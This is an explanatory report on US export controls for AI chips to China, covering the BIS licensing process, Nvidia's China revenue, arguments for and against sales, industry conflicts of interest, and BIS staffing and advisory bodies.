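# Company profit and national security in AI chip policy, and the officials who rely on industry expertise

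## How AI chip export controls work and who decides

Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software or technology abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China on national security grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules and issues export licences. The companies subject to the rules, above all the chip designer Nvidia, earn money from the sales that BIS restricts. Their engineers also know more about the chips than the officials do, so officials have to learn much of what they need to know from the industry they regulate.

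AI chips perform a vast number of calculations at the same time, which suits them to both training an AI model (adjusting the model's internal numbers using large amounts of data) and running the finished model. These chips are scarce because they are hard to make, as ABC News explained in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Only a few companies have factories that can make them, and the chips need a fast kind of memory that is also in short supply. A buyer refused by the United States cannot easily find an equal product elsewhere.

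Rules about AI chips are largely rules about the products of one company, Nvidia. Its founders set out in 1993 to make graphics chips for computer games. In 2012 researchers in Toronto used its chips for AlexNet, a program that taught itself to recognise what is in a photograph, and Nvidia then moved its investment towards AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on Nvidia chips in November 2022, a month after the first controls. By its peak in October 2026 Nvidia's share price had risen more than 1,300 per cent from that launch, though the company has since lost over $2 trillion in market value, according to ABC News. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia "sits at the heart of the AI ecosystem" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

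The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives two motives for denying China the chips. The first is military. China's policy is to turn commercial advances in chips and AI to military use, so a sale to a civilian firm may help the Chinese armed forces. The second is to preserve the American lead in computing and AI while slowing China's progress. Critics answer that the controls push China to build its own industry, and that Chinese firms would stay more reliant on American suppliers if they could buy freely. This argument has some merit, but China adopted a policy of self-sufficiency in chips in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls, so the controls can at most have strengthened an existing aim.

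### The legal authority

The controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the President regulate exports of "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both civilian and military applications (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). Factories in Taiwan make many of the chips, but American law still applies to them. It covers foreign goods with more than a minimal share of American content and, under a separate rule, certain goods that foreign firms produce with American technology, software or equipment.

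Commerce shares responsibility for export controls with other agencies. The Act, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code ("War and National Defense"), requires the President to rely on the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence, and other agency heads where appropriate. The Secretary of Commerce sets up the licensing procedure, and the other agencies take part in it. Congress also asked for most decisions within 30 days and banned any fee for considering an application. That ban became controversial once the government began asking for a share of chip sales.

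An export licence is government permission for a specific export that the rules otherwise forbid. How hard it is to get depends on the review policy BIS applies to the product and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, and some lawyers regard this as close to a ban. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its facts, with no presumption.

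### One application, step by step

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to a data centre company in Shanghai. It applies electronically to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the processing time starts when BIS registers the application. BIS's *Part 750*, the chapter of the export regulations on processing applications, allows the following times.

| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
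|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Agency review | Defense, State, Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The committee's chair | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | Any agency that disagrees | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | Any dissenting agency | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the President | Head of a dissenting agency | 5 | 90 |

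In the first nine days, BIS checks that the application is complete and that Nvidia has classified the chip correctly. Its staff also consider how reliable each party to the deal is and look at any available intelligence. BIS may then approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse it, or refer it to the other departments. Those departments have the right to review any application but may waive that right for whole categories of applications.

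Under the regulations, the government controls AI chips for "regional stability", a main concern of the Defense and State Departments. The Energy Department looks mainly at the spread of nuclear weapons. Each department recommends approval, approval with conditions, or refusal, and must support a refusal with reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If a department doesn't send a recommendation with reasons within 30 days, it is treated as having no objection, so a department short of chip specialists can lose its chance to object by missing the deadline.

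If the departments agree, the case ends there; otherwise it goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair weighs their recommendations and anything the applicant presents in person at an open session. The regulation limits this stage to 14 days, though the Bureau of Industry and Security's page *Operating Committee (OC)* gives 14 days as an average. A department that still objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, but only in writing and through a Senate-confirmed official or someone acting in such a post. After that, only the head of the department can take the objection further, first to the Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs, and then to the President. A career analyst's doubts about a sale therefore go no further than the Operating Committee unless a political appointee takes them up.

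The time limits for these steps add up to 90 days, the legal limit for deciding an application or sending it to the President. Cases can take longer because the clock stops for some tasks, such as when BIS checks the buyer's identity and reliability or the State Department seeks assurances from the buyer's government.

An approval covers only the chips, uses and parties that the application describes. BIS can revoke it without notice, and it is void from the start if the applicant lied or concealed a material fact. If BIS plans to refuse an application, it sends a letter with its reasons and any changes that might alter the decision. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS tells the applicant by the 45th day that it has changed its decision, the refusal becomes final, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

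A policy that allows exports does not guarantee sales. In February 2026, more than two months after President Donald Trump decided to allow H200 exports to China, a Commerce official testified that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

### Rules without a public comment period

Most American agencies must publish a draft rule and invite comments before adopting it. The Act exempts export controls from that requirement and from the general law on court review of agency decisions. The U.S. Code does require advance notice to the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee, with an explanation of each proposed change.

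BIS used the exemption for the H200 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which took effect the day it was published. It used the exemption again in November for *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Remote access means using chips in another country through a cloud service, without importing them. The November rule requires licences for chips going to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that legally sold chips will be diverted to a forbidden buyer, place or use. The public could comment for 60 days, but only after the rule was in force.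 Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with pending sales got 90 days to obtain licences.

Such haste makes sense because a long public process warns buyers, who can stockpile chips before the limit takes effect. The Congressional Research Service suspects that slow rulemaking has already let Chinese firms do this. But haste also means that outside engineers, rival companies and the people who must comply see the text late. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that parts of the November rule were unexpected and would matter to a wide range of industries.

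Companies can still take part when the process is closed to the public. The Congressional Research Service noted reports that BIS was consulting Nvidia in September 2025 about the B30, a chip the company was developing for China. Without a comment period, officials choose whom to consult, and nobody else can see or respond to what those people tell them.

The courts are unlikely to provide the missing scrutiny either. The Congressional Research Service examined the terms for H200 sales and could not say who would have the legal right to challenge them. The chipmakers might not want to sue, since a government that lost in court could refuse the licences.

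### Three jobs in one department

The Commerce Department promotes American trade. It also decides, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which sales of sensitive goods may go ahead, and it investigates exporters and buyers who break the rules. A large chip order from abroad increases trade, but it may also be a sale the department needs to block or investigate.

The promotional aim appears even in announcements of new restrictions. In the press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), Bureau of Industry and Security officials described the United States as committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. The bureau's mission statement also includes economic objectives alongside national security and foreign policy.

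Commerce has a separate assistant secretary for enforcement, David Peters, who testified about the H200. The inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia chips, is an example of enforcement work. According to a joint statement that the Department of Justice (2026) issued with Commerce, Commerce opened the inquiry in 2024 over possible violations and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check, an inspection to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as the buyer said. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation, because Commerce can impose penalties but does not prosecute crimes.

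Review by the other departments is the main safeguard against one of these jobs crowding out another. But it applies to individual licences, and the larger choices often come from above Commerce, including from the White House. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented its January 2026 rule as following an announcement that Trump had made five weeks earlier. BIS described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's security staff. The Act does not name Treasury, although the President may draw on other departments.

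### The main steps, 2022 to 2026

The entries up to August 2025 draw mainly on the timeline of the Congressional Research Service.

- October 2022: BIS requires licences to send advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, to China.
- October 2023: BIS adds the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to fall just below the limits.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries.
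- April 2025: The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, a later Nvidia chip for China.
- May 2025: Commerce announces the withdrawal of the diffusion rule, which it never enforced.
- July and August 2025: BIS reverses course and allows H20 sales, with 15% of the proceeds going to the government.
- December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% payment to the government.
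- January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigns after reports about his private relationships; Nvidia reinstates him the same month.
- 19 November 2026: The remote access rule takes effect and formally repeals the diffusion rule.
- 3 December 2026: Huang testifies before the Senate Banking Committee.

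At that hearing, Huang said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Prosecutors have sent Nvidia subpoenas in smuggling cases, but an unnamed source in AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) said they are treating the company as a witness, not as the focus. The Senate Banking Committee wants the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear. The White House said he had agreed to testify, according to EconoTimes's *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

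### Capture and dependence

Critics of chip policy often speak of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry, through its own action or intent, repeatedly directs public policy away from the public interest and towards its own. It would be capture if chipmakers lobbied before every revision of the rules to exempt whichever product then sold best in China, and officials agreed each time against the advice of their own security analysts. A single licence granted at a company's request would not be enough, since the officials may have had sound reasons of their own to think the sale harmless.

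Information dependence is an official's reliance on a regulated company for facts that the official cannot check. It can occur even when the official does not favour the company. To qualify for case-by-case review under the H200 rule, a company must certify that its exports to China will not delay any order from an American customer. The evidence for this is in the company's own order book and production plans. The Bureau of Industry and Security committed to confirming relevant parts of such certifications, but an official who has only the company's figures can check whether they add up, not whether they are complete. Officials depend less on the company for information about the chip's performance, because an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the deal must test samples that it picks itself before export.

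## Where the seller's interest and the security interest diverge

An official who relies on a company for facts has less to worry about if the company and the public want the same outcome. Nvidia wants to sell AI chips to China because it makes money on them. The public may also gain from these sales, through taxes, jobs and American influence over the technology that other countries use. The two interests conflict only when a sale does the country more harm than good. The central dispute in chip policy is whether sales to China do more harm than good.

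### What China is worth to Nvidia

The table shows Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January. The annual figures come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, a copy of a table in the company's annual report, and the half-year figures come from the quarterly report Nvidia (2026) filed in August.

| Period | Total revenue | From customers based in China | Share |
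|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $177.8 billion | $12.4 billion | 7% |

China's share fell mainly because sales elsewhere grew so fast. If Chinese customers had spent $25 billion again in the year to January 2026, their share would still have dropped to about 11 per cent.

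These figures depend on how Nvidia assigns revenue to countries. In late 2025 it began to count revenue by the location of its direct customer's headquarters, a method it considers more representative, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). For the quarter to July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported $2.8 billion from customers with a billing address in China, while the newer method gives $4.0 billion for the same quarter.

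Nvidia's reported revenue from China does not measure how many of its AI chips end up there. In the quarter to July 2026, that revenue was $7.9 billion, more than Nvidia earned worldwide outside its data centre business. Yet H200s and similar chips shipped to China brought in less than 1 per cent of data centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Unless Chinese customers bought nearly every gaming and workstation chip Nvidia sold anywhere, the China figure must include other data centre goods, some of which may be systems that Chinese-owned manufacturers bought for customers in other countries.

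Nvidia's largest single loss came from the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. When the government began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, Nvidia had stock and purchase commitments for a product it could no longer freely sell. It took a $4.5 billion charge, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue. It also expected to lose $8 billion of H20 revenue the following quarter, according to Alpha Spread's *Q1-2026 Earnings Call*.

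The government's change of mind that summer did not bring the sales back. In August 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the H20 could earn up to $5 billion in a quarter if geopolitical problems eased, Fortune reported. But she said on the same call that the company had not yet shipped any H20s under its new licences (*Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). By November licensed sales had reached only about $50 million, according to Game Industry Library (2025). The H200 followed a similar course in 2026, and Nvidia took a smaller charge of $0.4 billion for surplus stock.

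Nvidia has grown without these sales. It announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, double the figure of a year earlier. Its forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumes no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The Chinese market is still large enough to be worth lobbying for. Huang told CNBC in May 2025 that China's AI chip market could reach about $50 billion within two or three years, roughly a tenth of Nvidia's annual sales at its October 2026 rate.

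### Who gains from a sale and who pays for a mistake

Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 per cent, so a sale of $1 billion typically leaves it with $750 million after the cost of the goods. It records that money in the quarter of the sale. If the buyer later uses the chips to develop weapons or to break into American computer networks, the harm falls on people who had no part in the deal, perhaps years afterwards. Economists call this kind of effect on outsiders an externality. Nvidia could face penalties for an illegal sale, but it would owe nothing for harm that resulted from a legal one.

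A company's financial interest in a sale can affect even honest managers' judgement of the security risk. They know exactly how much a lost order would cost the company, while any harm from the sale is uncertain and would fall on others. They can be the wrong people to decide whether the sale should go ahead, even if they sincerely believe the harm is small.

Nvidia's bonus plan softened even the commercial loss for its executives. After the H20 controls, the plan automatically lowered the top revenue goal for the year from $190 billion to $160 billion, The Energy Mag reported. The change made no difference, because the company beat the original goal and its top executives received the maximum payout. They have more to lose from a fall in the share price. The chief executive's pay for the year was $162.2 million by one official measure, largely because the shares had risen.

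In theory, a charge on each sale could align the seller's interest with the security interest. If the seller had to pay for the full expected harm, it would make only the sales that were worth more to it than that harm. The 25 per cent payment on H200s does not do this because it is based on the chip's value, regardless of who will use it. Nvidia pays the same rate on a chip for an online shop as on one for a company with military customers.

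The government collects the payment as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing, and Nvidia reported that it had been unable to pass any of the cost on to its customers. Lewis (2026), in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, cites an estimate that the payments would raise $6.5 billion, about 0.13 per cent of American tax revenue. At mid-2026 shipment levels, they would come to less than $225 million a quarter. This revenue would be little compensation if the sales caused a serious security loss, and it gives the government its own small financial reason to approve them.

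### The case for selling

The main argument for selling is that it keeps China dependent on American technology. Programmers write AI software for a particular family of chips, and moving it to another family takes time and money. As long as Chinese developers can buy from Nvidia, they have little reason to switch, and Huawei, the Chinese maker of the main rival chips, struggles to attract them. If the United States cuts off the supply, they have to switch, and Huawei gains customers, income and many programmers who find the faults in its products. It can later sell the improved products abroad.

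Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that this was already happening. It said its exclusion from China's data centres had helped competitors build "larger developer and customer ecosystems to challenge us worldwide". It added that the controls also affect buyers outside China. A customer in Europe or Southeast Asia may leave American chips out of a design because it fears a future rule will stop it from buying or reselling them. Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, and he blamed the American controls, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026).

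Officials have made similar arguments. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that selling H200s under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and the bureau said Trump's decision was meant to strengthen national security. Kessler didn't estimate how many developers the sales would keep on American chips or how much business Huawei would lose. David Sacks, the White House "AI czar" at the time of the H20 decision, defended chip sales by arguing that a ban would hand Huawei the Chinese market.

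In *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, Moriarty (2026) reports that Sacks, after leaving his post as White House AI czar, put the American lead in AI at six to nine months. Sacks was warning against too much regulation of AI, but his estimate also poses a problem for both sides of the debate over chip controls. If the lead is that short after four years of controls, they have not held China far back. But a country with a six-month lead has more reason to worry about a large shipment of chips than one with a five-year lead.

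Huang has also played down the risk that Nvidia's products would help the Chinese armed forces, in a CNN interview described in Butts's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears*. In May 2026 he went further and said that China had "more than ample" technology for its own security needs, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. This is a reasonable answer to the military case for the controls, since an army probably needs far fewer chips than a whole AI industry and will get priority for whatever China can make. But it does not address the aim of preserving the American lead in AI. Huang told CNBC the same month that demand in China was "quite large", according to a repost by Ubirata Online, so Chinese companies evidently want many more chips than they have.

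Another argument is that foreign sales pay for American research. Kress made a broader version of it in August 2025: "Every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy." Nvidia's accounts are evidence against the claim about research. In the first half of the 2027 financial year, with almost no AI chip sales to China, the company spent $13.4 billion on research and development, 62 per cent more than in the same months a year earlier, and $39.8 billion on buying back its own shares. A company with that much spare cash does not need Chinese sales to fund its research. The argument would be stronger for a smaller chipmaker, or for Nvidia in a year when its other sales had collapsed.

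### The case for denial

Opponents of the sales say that imported chips relieve the one shortage that China cannot quickly solve by itself. Lewis argues that China matches the United States in data and algorithms, has many capable researchers, and has more electricity for AI data centres. A shortage of computing power holds it back, because American and allied restrictions keep its factories from buying the best chipmaking machines.

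Lewis supports this with estimates from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The estimates are in H200-equivalents, the number of H200s with the same processing power. The think tank averaged several forecasts to estimate that Huawei would produce about 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026. It calculated that the January rule would let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell China up to 900,000. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock that month, so much of this was available without any new manufacturing. Buying between 700,000 and 900,000 would have given China roughly three times as much new computing power as Huawei could supply alone. For comparison, Lewis puts OpenAI's entire computing power in October 2025 at 1.1 million H200-equivalents.

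Huawei's chips also lag behind Nvidia's in quality. Its best chip in early 2026, the Ascend 910C, performed about 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100, which is older than the H200. Huawei did not plan to release a chip close to the H200 until the end of 2027. On that schedule, selling the H200 in early 2026 would give Chinese companies such a chip almost two years before they could buy a comparable one at home.

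The behaviour of Chinese buyers supports the claim that computing power is scarce. Lewis reports an expert estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. People do not usually smuggle goods they already have plenty of. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, said in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than the best closed models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it. The company planned to close the gap by using more.

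The two camps disagree most about whether an extra Nvidia chip replaces a Huawei chip. If Huawei has chips it cannot sell, each H200 takes a customer away from it, and the dependence argument works as its supporters describe. But if Huawei already sells everything it can make, the H200 just adds to China's total. The estimates above favour the second description, at least for 2026, because demand was well above what Huawei's factories could produce. Huang's own remarks also support it, since he described a record year for Huawei and demand that was still large.

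Supporters of sales can reply that this argument covers too short a period. Without a foreign rival at home, Huawei can charge more, plan with more confidence, and put the profits into better chips for 2028 or 2030. That is plausible, though nobody can measure it yet. It also depends on China leaving its companies free to choose Nvidia, which it did not do in 2025 and 2026.

### Beijing's limits on buying American chips

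When Washington began licensing H20 exports in August 2025, the Chinese government restricted purchases of the chip and, according to Lewis, told technology companies to give priority to Huawei's chips. In September, China's competition regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the terms on which China approved its takeover of Mellanox, a networking company. The regulator considered that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by following American export rules and offering them weaker products.

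The H200 met the same resistance. China at first blocked imports "unless necessary", Lewis wrote in February 2026. By May BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had still not formally approved the imports (MLex, *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay*, 2026). The first chips arrived in August under case-by-case import licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Each company had to keep most of its H200 allowance outside mainland China.

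That last condition protects the home market for Chinese chips, but it does not stop Chinese AI companies from using American ones in data centres abroad. Beijing appears to want its AI developers to have the computing power and its chipmakers to have the domestic customers. If so, this would weaken the dependence argument, since a government that rations a foreign product to protect its own industry will not let that industry decline because the product is better. A Chinese agency has also endorsed efficiency standards for data centre chips, and Nvidia fears that the government could use them to keep its products out even if Washington lifted every control.

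Nvidia blames American policy for part of this distrust. After members of Congress proposed mandatory tracking features for chips, the Chinese government publicly asked whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which put customers off. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The timing supports the company's account of that episode. But China's policy of self-sufficiency is older than the dispute, and the Chinese government restricted the H20 and the H200 when Washington was relaxing its rules.

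The refusals may also be temporary. Some experts whom Lewis mentions saw them as a bargaining tactic to get something better, such as the newer Blackwell chips, since the refusal of the H20 came before the offer of the much more powerful H200. Huang said in May 2026, "My view is that the market will open over time," as quoted in The Financial News' *Jensen Huang Says China Will Eventually Open Its AI Chip Market* (2026). An American official who takes either view seriously has to consider what the next concession would be worth to China, and cannot use the low sales of 2026 to predict the effect of a more generous rule.

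Beijing's limits also weaken the case for denial. The estimate of 900,000 chips was a ceiling, and actual shipments were far below it. As a result, most of the harm that opponents predicted from the January rule had not happened by mid-2026, more because of the Chinese government than because of any American safeguard.

On this evidence, the conflict of interest is real, but its size depends on the product. For gaming chips, most of which Nvidia can sell to China without a licence, the company and the public probably want much the same thing. For AI chips well ahead of anything Huawei can make in quantity, Nvidia would earn the profit and China would gain computing power it could not get elsewhere. The United States would benefit overall only if the dependence argument were right, and its supporters have yet to show that sales slowed Huawei down.

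### Companies that gain from tight controls

Some of Nvidia's opponents in this debate also have a commercial interest. American AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from their models, and they benefit when a chip shortage weakens Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek, which often offer models that anyone can download. Nvidia told investors that demand for such open models increases the use of its chips, and warned that restrictions on applications built on Chinese ones, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, could hurt its business. A rule that slows DeepSeek therefore helps American model developers and costs Nvidia money, whether or not it makes the country safer.

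Anthropic has publicly supported strict chip controls, and Nvidia has attacked it for doing so. After Anthropic called for tighter rules in the spring of 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that American companies should focus on innovation and that the country could not win in AI by manipulating regulators. In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already denied that the controls were a way to avoid competing with China. He wrote that their purpose was to stop an authoritarian government from gaining military dominance through AI.

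Outsiders cannot verify the motive stated in the reply, and Anthropic would gain from a shortage of chips in China even if the essay were entirely sincere. Nvidia would likewise gain from selling chips there even if Huang sincerely believes the dependence argument. An official hearing from either company should give most weight to claims that others can check, such as how many chips Huawei makes.

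A simpler reason for cloud companies to favour controls is that they are waiting for chips. Nvidia reported supply constraints in August 2026. According to Lewis, TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes its chips, could meet only about a third of the demand for its most advanced production. If controls stop Nvidia from selling a chip to Shanghai, that chip, or the factory time to make another, becomes available to a buyer elsewhere. The largest cloud companies and similar customers would be among the first to benefit. They already account for more than half of Nvidia's data centre revenue, at $48.7 billion in the quarter to July 2026.

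The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in October 2025 as part of a defence bill, would give American buyers first claim on chips that China also wants. Nvidia told investors that the act could let private parties overturn the government's licensing decisions. Nvidia's critics raise the same objection against the company, that businesses with money at stake would be steering national security policy.

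Nvidia now invests heavily in its own customers, which makes the line between chipmakers and AI developers less clear. By July 2026 it held equity investments of $99 billion. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments connected with a campus in Ohio where OpenAI will rent data centres full of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia therefore has some financial reason to care how quickly Chinese AI developers advance, since it might have to cover part of the bill if Chinese competition left OpenAI unable to pay. That reason is less immediate than its incentive to sell to China, because the first of those data centres should open in the 2029 financial year, while a chip sold to China adds to revenue in the quarter it ships.

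## Getting technical advice from an industry with a stake in the answer

An official deciding whether a chip may be exported to China has to know how well it performs, what a Chinese buyer could get instead, how many the company can make, and where the chips will end up. The companies that want to sell the chips know more about most of this than the government does.

Performance claims are the easiest to check, because Nvidia publishes specifications and anyone who can buy a chip can test it. But when a chip is still in development, as the B30 was in September 2025, officials have only the designer's figures until samples are available.

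Nobody in the United States has full information about foreign substitutes for American AI chips. Nvidia's sales staff have useful evidence because Chinese customers tell them how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. But Nvidia's case for selling to China is stronger if Huawei's chips are good, so officials have good reason to compare the company's account with estimates from intelligence agencies and outside researchers.

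Production figures are the hardest for outsiders to check. Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC know how many chips they will finish next quarter and who has ordered them, while everyone else has to estimate. Officials need these figures to judge whether exports to China would delay American orders. Even Nvidia may not know where its chips end up, because it sells many of them through server makers and distributors. Officials can send someone to check where the chips are, if they have the staff.

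### BIS's budget and staff

The table shows BIS's budget and its number of export control officers, who work abroad and check what happens to American goods. The 2025 figures come from Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) and Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The later figures come from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* and the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026). The last column shows the Trump administration's request; Congress decides the final amount.

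| | 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Export control officers abroad | 12 | 25 | More than 65 |

Nvidia spent about as much as BIS's entire 2026 budget on research and development every three days between February and July 2026.

The unit of BIS that writes the rules and handles licence applications has barely grown. It had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal agencies for Congress. Over the same period, BIS as a whole grew from 403 positions to 585, and more than half of the new positions went to an office that protects American communications networks from foreign suppliers. At the time of the audit, BIS had no long-term staffing plan. It had last made one in 2016, and when the auditors asked what became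 of it, the employees who had worked on it had left.

Many more people left BIS in 2025 and 2026. Among the first were Matt Borman, its longtime expert on rules for dual-use goods, and Eileen Albanese, a former director of its national security controls office, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). The fullest account, Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026, reprinted in full by TTNews), reports that by April 2026 BIS had about 430 employees, 101 (19 per cent) fewer than in 2024. The licensing unit had lost nearly a fifth of its staff, including at least 15 licensing officers, several engineers and the director responsible for chip licences. Ten of its twelve most senior jobs had changed hands since the start of 2025.

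A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked, and that BIS aimed to have 100 more staff by July. At the end of that month Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was still asking how many employees had left and how many BIS had replaced. In her letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she wrote that licence decisions took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023.

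The loss of experienced staff at BIS is better evidence of growing dependence on companies than longer waits are. Waits could also grow because BIS is reviewing applications more carefully, and the White House told Bloomberg that the days of "rubberstamping" were over. A licensing officer with ten years of chip cases may notice that a company's account has changed since its last application, while a new officer has to ask the company.

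The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has asked for more engineers. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) sought $6 million for 19 specialised posts, about $316,000 each, and its 2027 request is for 38. But some of the 38 would spend time in court. Mondaq describes their work as a mix of licence decisions and technical testimony, while Sheppard Mullin mentions only testimony in criminal prosecutions. Most of the new money in both requests would go to enforcement, which does little to help officials decide what the rules should be.

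### Who advises the government

BIS has technical advisory committees for different kinds of goods, including computers and chips, made up of people from the affected companies and officials from Commerce and other departments. Industry members can serve for at most four years in a row, and they need a security clearance because officials may show them classified material. Members appointed to represent an industry do not have to file the financial reports that government employees file; the safeguard is that everyone in the room knows who they work for. The committees announce their meetings in advance but can close any part that deals with classified information or company secrets, which would cover most useful discussion of an unreleased chip.

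The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) gives advice at a much higher level. Its first 13 members, named in the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026), include the chief executives Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD. David Sacks and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, are the co-chairs. Only one of the 13 is a university scientist. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 members were university scientists and only two were chief executives, according to Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026). Companies used to send their heads of research or chief technology officers, who also had an employer to think of but were closer to the technical work and did not have to answer to shareholders for sales.

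PCAST has no formal decision-making power, as R&D World noted, though a seat on it gives members access to the President. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called the council rife with conflicts of interest. Kratsios said it would focus on American workers and on keeping the country's technological lead.

Part-time advisers often serve as special government employees, temporary officials who are expected to work at most 130 days a year and may keep private jobs under looser ethics rules. They report their financial interests to ethics officials, but the reports can remain confidential. Warren complained about this confidentiality in a letter on Sacks's ethics waiver (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). For PCAST, journalists found some of the information elsewhere. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) used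 wealth rankings and disclosed shareholdings to link every member to AI.

The largest companies need committees less. *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Trump personally intervened to get Huang reinstated at Nvidia in November 2026. A chief executive with that kind of support can raise a licence problem directly. Other companies may be able to do the same. Several people told Bloomberg that when chip companies complained about delays, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told them to call him to have a licence approved.

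BIS's specialists, meanwhile, were reportedly under orders not to discuss cases informally with applicants, as Sheppard Mullin told its clients. If both accounts are right, a company's engineers can no longer talk informally with the BIS staff best able to spot a weak technical claim, while its executives can still argue their case to a political appointee.

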